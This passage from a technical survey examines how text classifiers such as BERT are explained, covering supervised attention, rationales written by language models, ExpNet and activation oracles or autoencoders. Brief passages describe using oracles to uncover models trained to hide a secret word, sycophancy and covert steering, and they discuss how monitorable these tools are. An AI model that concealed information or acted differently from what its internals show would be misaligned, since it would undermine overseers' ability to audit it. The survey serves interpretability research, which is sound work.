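Pruthi and colleagues deliberately penalised attention to certain words, which produced models that still used those words but gave them little attention. Supervised attention unintentionally creates similar pressure, because the weights sum to 1 and moving attention to the marked words leaves less for the rest. If BERT relies on the name "CineVault" and the rationales mark "dull", training may produce a reassuring heat map even though the label still depends on the name.

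Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on the other side in *X-MuTeST*. They trained hate speech classifiers in English, Hindi and Telugu with human rationales, then explained them with LIME. LIME uses only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so a shift in attention that leaves the outputs unchanged can't affect its explanations. The training changed what one of their English models responded to. The F1 between LIME's top words and the words humans had marked rose from 0.389 to 0.467, and comprehensiveness rose from 0.650 to 0.745.

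One likely reason is that Rehman and colleagues calculated their weights from the similarity between each token's final vector and the final [CLS] vector, instead of training BERT-style attention weights. The extra loss therefore changed the network's final vectors directly. Eilertsen and colleagues report that with an earlier method that did supervise BERT's attention heads, LIME's match with human marks fell slightly, from 0.468 to 0.452.

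Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, found that supervised attention doesn't always improve even the heat map. In news sentences that experts had annotated for bias, the last layer's match with the experts' marks improved in two versions of RoBERTa but got worse in two versions of BERT. They also masked the marked words and restored the original outputs of up to 30 attention heads to see how much of the prediction returned. This tests whether a few heads carry the relevant information, not whether a heat map ranks the words correctly. Supervised attention clearly helped in one model and tended to hurt in the two largest.

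### Where the language model comes in

In all these experiments the rationales came from people or simple rules. *X-MuTeST* comes closest to using rationales from a language model, but Llama 3.1 doesn't supply any of the training targets. Human rationales guide the attention in the first stage of training. In the second, the targets come from the classifier's scores for single words and groups of two or three words, which a program compares with the score for the whole text. The program adds Llama's words to the classifier's top words only at the end.

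The final list can therefore include words that the classifier never used. On the Hindi posts, the words Llama chose matched the human marks with an F1 of 0.426, almost as high as the combined system's 0.434. Yet Llama classified only 51.7% of those posts correctly, compared with 87.5% for the combined system. Because Llama could match the human marks without classifying the posts accurately, its rationales are a poor guide to how an accurate classifier works.

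A developer who wants the rationale to affect the prediction can build it into the calculation. *Less Is Moral* (2026) does this in a classifier that detects moral themes. A separate component, trained on human marks, predicts which words belong to the rationale. The classifier mixes these predictions with its own attention and uses the result to average the token vectors:

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{base}}+\alpha\,a^{\text{rat}}$$

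Training also sets α. If "dull" has a weight of 0.1 in the classifier's attention and 0.6 in the predicted rationale, an α of 0.5 gives it a combined weight of 0.35. A language model, rather than people, could supply the training marks. The weights would then affect the prediction, although the vector at "dull" could still carry information from "CineVault".

### ExpNet leaves the classifier alone

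George Mihaila's *Learning to Explain* (January 2026) used a language model's rationales more directly. Its ExpNet is a small network that reads the attention of a BERT classifier without changing it. For each token, ExpNet takes the attention weights from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in all 12 heads of BERT's last layer, which gives 24 numbers.

$$f_j=\left[A^{(1)}_{\text{CLS},j},\dots,A^{(12)}_{\text{CLS},j},\;A^{(1)}_{j,\text{CLS}},\dots,A^{(12)}_{j,\text{CLS}}\right]$$

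$$\hat y_j=\sigma\big(w_2\cdot\text{ReLU}(W_1 f_j+b_1)+b_2\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer has 16 units, so the network has only 417 parameters. Its output $\hat y_j$ is the probability that a person would mark the token, and ExpNet highlights every token above 0.5. The network's inputs don't include the word itself or BERT's predicted label.

Mihaila trained and tested ExpNet on SST-2, HateXplain and the ungrammatical sentences from CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. HateXplain already had human rationales. For the other two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the important words in 5,971 training sentences from SST-2 and 2,426 from CoLA. Mihaila had chosen Claude over three other language models by comparing each model's marks with the human ones in HateXplain, and had refined the prompts with 30 hand-marked examples per dataset. Claude's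 marks matched human ones with an F1 of 0.66 on SST-2 and 0.88 on CoLA. Mihaila left out sentences that either Claude or BERT labelled incorrectly.

Most words in a text are unimportant, so a network could do well by rejecting nearly everything. Mihaila therefore used focal loss, which gives less weight to easy tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\alpha_t(1-p_t)^2\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that ExpNet assigns to the correct answer, and $\alpha_t$ balances important against unimportant tokens. The squared factor is 0.01 when $p_t$ is 0.9 and 0.25 when $p_t$ is 0.5.

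### The scores on an unseen task

In each experiment, ExpNet learned from two datasets and then explained a BERT classifier trained on the third. Mihaila compared the words ExpNet highlighted with the rationales for that dataset. The table gives the F1 scores, along with the best score from an established method in each column.

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
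| Best established method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

ExpNet came first on all three datasets, but its 95% confidence interval overlapped its closest competitor's on every dataset except HateXplain. The HateXplain result is also the most relevant to language-model rationales, because every training label in that experiment came from Claude. Trained on those labels, ExpNet matched human marks on a different task better than the other methods did. It explained about 14 texts a second, compared with 19 for raw attention and 0.12 for LIME.

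The CoLA column needs more caution because it gives almost no evidence of which established methods rank words well. The random baseline beats all twelve of them, and their scores range only from 0.323 to 0.356. (Mihaila counts thirteen, but that includes the random baseline.) The established methods highlighted the top 15 words, and most CoLA sentences are so short that this meant nearly every word. Raw attention had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.214, the same as highlighting every word would produce.

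The random score itself is also suspicious. If a share b of the words is marked and a method highlights a random share q, its precision is b and its recall is q on average, so

$$F_1=\frac{2bq}{b+q}\le\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With b = 0.214, the limit is 0.353, so the figure of 0.387 for random highlighting is probably an error. ExpNet's 0.468 is still well above the score from highlighting everything.

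On the other two datasets, ExpNet's advantage comes partly from how many words it highlights. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of highlighted words to words marked in the rationales. On HateXplain, this ratio was 0.50 for raw attention, which was limited to nine words, and 1.03 for ExpNet. Raw attention was more precise, at 0.541 compared with 0.466, but found fewer of the marked words. On SST-2, ExpNet highlighted 2.3 times as many words as were marked.

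AUROC avoids this problem because it measures only whether marked words rank above unmarked ones. ExpNet had the highest AUROC on SST-2, but some gradient-based methods did slightly better on CoLA and HateXplain, so its lead in F1 doesn't mean it always ranks words best.

It is also unclear how independent the test labels were. The main text describes two people annotating the SST-2 and CoLA test sets independently, but the appendix describes them verifying a subset of rationales that Claude had written. If they only corrected Claude's marks, the scores on those datasets partly measure how well ExpNet imitates Claude.

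### Why these scores don't measure faithfulness

F1 and AUROC compare ExpNet's output with the words a person or Claude would mark, so they measure plausibility. The rationales would be the same for any classifier that gave the same label. If BERT relied on "CineVault" and the rationale marked "dull" and "tedious", ExpNet would get a perfect score by marking only those two words and leaving out the one that decided the label.

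Half of ExpNet's inputs can't have affected BERT's prediction. These are the 12 last-layer weights for attention from a token to [CLS], which change only that token's own final vector, and the output layer doesn't use that vector. Yet when Mihaila trained ExpNet on these weights alone, it reached an F1 of 0.503 on HateXplain, higher than the 0.473 of the full version. Mihaila interprets this as a sign that offensive words directly influence the classification, but the weights can help identify offensive words without having helped BERT classify the post.

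Mihaila defends the choice of measure by citing the weaknesses of deletion tests. These tests produce unnatural texts, and there is no record of the model's true reasoning. Deleting an important word can also leave the prediction unchanged, because the network can compensate through other routes. Mihaila considers agreement with human rationales more principled for high-stakes uses, where people must be able to understand the explanation.

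These are good reasons to interpret deletion scores carefully, but agreement with people still isn't evidence about BERT. It is also most important for an explanation to expose a bad reason when the stakes are high. Plausibility is a sensible goal if the highlights only have to help someone find the relevant words quickly, but Claude could then mark the words itself, and ExpNet's main advantage would be its low cost.

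### A deletion test for ExpNet

A researcher could test ExpNet's faithfulness on a BERT classifier with a known flaw. Adding the name "CineVault" to most of the negative reviews in the training data, and to very few positive ones, would train BERT to rely on the name. The researcher could confirm this reliance by replacing the name with another in some test reviews. The fine-tuning data should also include partly masked reviews, so that BERT learns to classify text with gaps.

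The researcher would then use ExpNet, raw attention, gradient-weighted attention, Claude and random selection in turn to choose the same number of words to mask in each test review. The reviews should include some that BERT misclassifies, since those predictions most need explaining. The numbers below are invented and show the average fall in the probability of the predicted class.

| Words masked | Ordinary reviews | Reviews with "CineVault" |
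|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Claude's rationale | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| ExpNet's words, if it imitates rationales | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| ExpNet's words, if it detects what BERT uses | 0.45 | 0.50 |

ExpNet would have to beat Claude's rationale, especially on the reviews that contain the site's name. Beating random words would be too weak a test, because a good guess from the text alone could do that.

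The comparison should also include a second copy of ExpNet, trained to predict how much BERT's output changes when a word is removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned their coefficients for attention heads from removal effects in the same way. Both copies would take the same 24 inputs and have 417 parameters. If only the copy trained on removal effects identified "CineVault", the attention weights must contain the necessary information, and the original ExpNet would have missed the word because it was trained on rationales.

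## Can a language model describe a classifier's internal states directly?

Attention weights and attribution scores reduce a classifier's computation to one number per word. The classifier's internal vectors, called activations, contain far more information, but people can't interpret them by looking at them. In the base version of BERT, the vector for a single token has 768 numbers. Researchers have therefore started to put these vectors into a language model's prompt, in place of words, and ask the model what they contain. A language model used this way is an activation reader.

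### Vectors in place of words

Two methods from 2024 established the approach. With Patchscopes, a researcher runs the model being explained on a text and saves one token's vector from one layer. A second copy of the model then processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and the saved vector replaces one of the copy's own vectors. The copy needs no training because it already works with vectors of this kind. LatentQA instead inserts the vectors of all the tokens from one layer and fine-tunes the copy to answer questions about them.

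Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a much wider range of questions. Suppose the explained model is Qwen3-8B, an open text generator, and the text is a film review. The researcher saves the vectors of three tokens after layer 18, about halfway through the network. The oracle is another copy of Qwen3-8B, and its prompt contains a question mark as a placeholder for each vector:

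> Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each saved vector v to the oracle's own vector h at the matching placeholder:

$$h'=h+\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), h has a length of 5, so the program rescales v to (0, 5) and adds it to h to get (3, 9). A v of (0, 200) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of the saved vector but not its length. The oracle then answers the question, and training adjusts its parameters to make the correct answer more likely.

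Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples. In more than half of them, the oracle had to reproduce words that came just before or after the saved tokens. Others were yes/no questions based on seven classification datasets, and the dataset's label for the text determined the correct answer. This teaches the oracle to report the review's sentiment. If a classifier wrongly labelled a negative review as positive, the correct answer to "Is this review positive?" would still be "no".

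The oracles could also report things that weren't in the text. In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little information.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, raised the oracles' average score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Better training questions helped most, and repeated sampling made the answers more reliable. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement. Oracles trained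 for narrow tasks matched linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the same vectors, but never clearly beat them.

### Answers from experiments on the model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used experiments on the explained model to determine the correct explanations. In one task, they ran Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A". They then trained an explainer to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer, and what the new answer would be. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted both correctly for 83.4% of the questions, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama 3.1 8B and 8.9% for an untrained Qwen3-8B.

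In this task, the explainer received only the question and the hint, without any vectors, so Qwen's advantage over Llama probably came from sharing the explained model's parameters. This kind of training makes more sense for explaining a classifier than training on questions about the text, because the correct answers describe what changes the output.

Natural language autoencoders don't need correct answers at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a vector h and another to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction $\hat h$. The measure is the share of variance explained,

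$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average vector. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Researchers can also use the second model to test whether what a description says affects the output. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the description of its vector at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They used the second model to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, then added the difference between the two to Claude's own vector. Claude then changed its rhyme about half the time.

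Many statements in these descriptions are nevertheless false. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details were. The same post describes an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B whose training started from deliberately false descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary version, although over 99% of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that the descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the reconstruction depends heavily on that word. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a description is true.

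Different methods also produce different descriptions of the same vector. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an oracle's answers and an autoencoder's descriptions shared only a minority of their concepts.

### Would the text alone have been enough?

An activation reader can give good answers without revealing anything about the explained model. If the vectors encode the words "a dull, tedious film", the reader can recover them and judge the review on its own. The obvious control is to give the same language model the text and the question without the vectors.

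Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues ran this control in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) on six kinds of factual question, such as naming a country's currency, that earlier papers had used to test readers. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Explained model | Patchscopes | LatentQA | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
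| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The vectors gave no advantage, even though Patchscopes had many attempts at each question and needed only one correct answer. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also trained a model to rebuild the text from Llama's vectors. A language model that read only the rebuilt text did about as well as LatentQA on most of the questions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to rebuild the text and another to answer from it. This method did better than earlier ones that answer questions directly from the vectors. Rebuilding the text is useful for finding out what a vector contains, but someone explaining a classifier's label already has the text.

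Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues then fine-tuned the explained model on facts about invented people, with invented foods, countries and so on. The readers hadn't been trained on these facts and never got one right. When only the reader was trained on the facts, the readers wrongly attributed them to the explained model in 12–50% of cases. Activation oracles did somewhat better in a similar test by Karvonen and colleagues, which used real foods and countries. The open models' oracles got about 14% right, compared with 5% without training, and Claude Haiku 3.5's got 35% right.

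Another control keeps the words the same and changes the model's state. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, collected 54 short phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that Qwen3-32B could write both when a problem was complete and when it lacked necessary information. They gave the oracle only the vectors at those words and asked whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same answer in both situations for 53 of the 54 phrases.

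Bauer and colleagues think some of the poor results understate what oracles can do, because Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "no" to everything. On a test for flattery, an oracle's accuracy was 50%, but it gave "yes" a higher probability for a flattering response than for an ordinary one 83% of the time. They also had an oracle explain why a model was about to change its line of reasoning. Given vectors from 50 tokens, it scored 2.10 out of 5, higher than the original Qwen3-8B scored with the full text.

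That comparison isn't quite fair, because the oracle had special training and the text-only model had none. Bauer and colleagues briefly tried a fairer comparison by training a model on the same tasks with the text instead of the vectors. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they consider the result too uncertain to count as strong evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model given the full text would also score well on all five tests they used to track their autoencoders' progress.

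The vectors help most clearly when someone has changed the model in a way that the text doesn't show. The secret words are one example. In another, Jakkli and colleagues pushed a model's vectors slightly towards "pirate". The text it wrote hardly changed, and a language model given that text didn't detect the change, but the oracle did. A classifier's undisclosed reliance on "CineVault" is a similar case, since nothing in the review reveals it.

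### Reading a BERT classifier

A different language model would have to interpret BERT's vectors, which it has never processed. BERT's vectors also have only 768 numbers, too few for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which uses vectors of 4,096. Li, Guo and colleagues convert between lengths with a learned matrix, which here would have 768 × 4,096, or about 3.1 million, entries.

Converting the vectors' length doesn't make them meaningful to the model reading them. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues used LatentQA to train Ministral to read Llama's vectors, Ministral's accuracy on currencies was 0.00, compared with 0.79 for Llama reading its own. Li, Guo and colleagues scored descriptions by how well they predicted where a vector's direction would be active in other texts. Llama's descriptions of its own vectors scored 49.7 out of 100, while Qwen's descriptions of Llama's vectors scored 21.1.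 Copying the description of the most similar vector in the training data scored 38.9.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports better results after more extensive training. A separate network, the adapter, turns each vector into a series of artificial tokens for the reader. Training first adjusts only the adapter, so that the reader can reproduce the original text. It then adjusts both the adapter and the reader to answer about 950,000 questions. After this training, Qwen3-4B read the vectors of Llama 3.1 8B almost as well as Llama did, with answers that had a similarity of 0.369 to the correct ones, compared with 0.379 for Llama.

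All the models explained in that study were text generators, and the reader did worse on sentiment than on concrete facts. Good answers to classification questions were also weak evidence that the reader was using the vectors, because training on the questions improved its answers considerably even when it received no vectors.

A developer would have to change both stages to adapt this method to BERT. The reader learned to reproduce the text only up to the chosen token, because a generator's vectors contain no information from later tokens. BERT's vectors do contain that information, so its reader should learn to reproduce the whole text.

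In the second stage, the questions should concern BERT's behaviour, for example "Would the label change without the word 'CineVault'?" Running BERT on the altered review would supply the answer. Questions about the vector's content are not enough because, if a linear output layer chooses between two classes, the label depends on only one direction in the final [CLS] vector. A reader could accurately describe what the vector contains in the other 767 directions without explaining the label. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* likewise describes its answers as a readout of what a vector contains rather than a causal explanation.

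The developer would also need to train the same language model on the same questions, with the review in place of the vectors. The comparison would be more informative with two BERT classifiers, one that relies on "CineVault" and one that doesn't. Both may label the same review "negative". A text-only explainer has to give the same answer for both if its input doesn't identify the classifier, so only an explainer that uses the vectors could reliably be right about each.

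A classifier built on a text generator, such as the decoder models Roitman describes, is an easier case. If the developer fine-tuned Qwen3-8B as the classifier, an existing oracle for Qwen3-8B could probably read its vectors. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on vectors from the original models, and the oracles still worked on fine-tuned versions. Llama 3 8B also described the vectors of Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, scoring 49.3 compared with 49.7. But the fine-tuned models in these experiments still generated text, so the developer would have to check that the oracle also works on a model trained to output labels.

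### Describing attention heads

Most of these readers use vectors from between the layers, after attention has mixed the tokens. A language model can explain the mixing itself by describing what each attention head does. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) outlines a method from 2024. The method starts with a neuron that predicts a particular token, finds prompts that strongly activate the neuron, and identifies the heads responsible. A language model then explains those heads.

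A written description is hard to test, because someone first has to decide what it predicts for a new sentence. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python programs. For each head, Claude received the largest attention weights on a sample of simple stories and wrote a program to calculate the head's attention weights from the text alone. Hayes and colleagues compared the program's weights $\hat A$ with the real weights A on new stories:

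$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

The average match was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama. BERT's heads were harder to predict, which Hayes and colleagues attribute to its bidirectional attention.

These averages use the best-fitting program for each head, chosen from all the programs written for that model. This was usually not the program Claude wrote for that head. Using only the program written for each head would lower the average by 15 percentage points for GPT-2, to about 54%, and by 39 points for TinyLlama, to about 35%. The lower figures are more relevant to whether a language model can look at one head and describe it correctly.

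Attention sinks also make a high score easier to reach. If a head always gives the first token 80% of its attention, a program that always selects the first token scores 0.8/1.2, or 67%. Programs of roughly this kind fit many of GPT-2's heads.

Hayes and colleagues also replaced real heads with their programs, starting with the best matches. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by as little as 16% on average. But on question-answering tasks, removing the heads did about as little harm as replacing them, until roughly half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's were gone. So the best-matched heads often contributed little to these tasks. The stories are also a narrow sample of text, and HeadVis showed that a head can behave differently on narrow text than it does in general.

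### What attention can add

A program for an attention head predicts where the head attends, but not how that affects the label. An activation reader might find "CineVault" in the [CLS] vector, but it doesn't show how the information got there, which attention weights can help to trace.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a case in which a language model directly described a model's internal states. Claude Opus 4.6 used a rigged tool that returned 492 as the answer to an arithmetic problem, but reported the correct answer, 491. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it used the tool. A separate analysis of Claude's internal features supported this, and showed that Claude attended more strongly to its own earlier result than to the tool's when it wrote the answer.

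For BERT, the attention from [CLS] could similarly suggest which tokens' vectors to read. If [CLS] attends strongly to a comma, a reader might show that the comma's vector contains a summary of the sentence or the name of the website. The reader's answer would still have to be tested on BERT's output. Reading vectors from inside the attention layers may be harder. In early experiments, Li, Guo and colleagues tried vectors from other parts of the network, and their explainers struggled to learn the correct descriptions.
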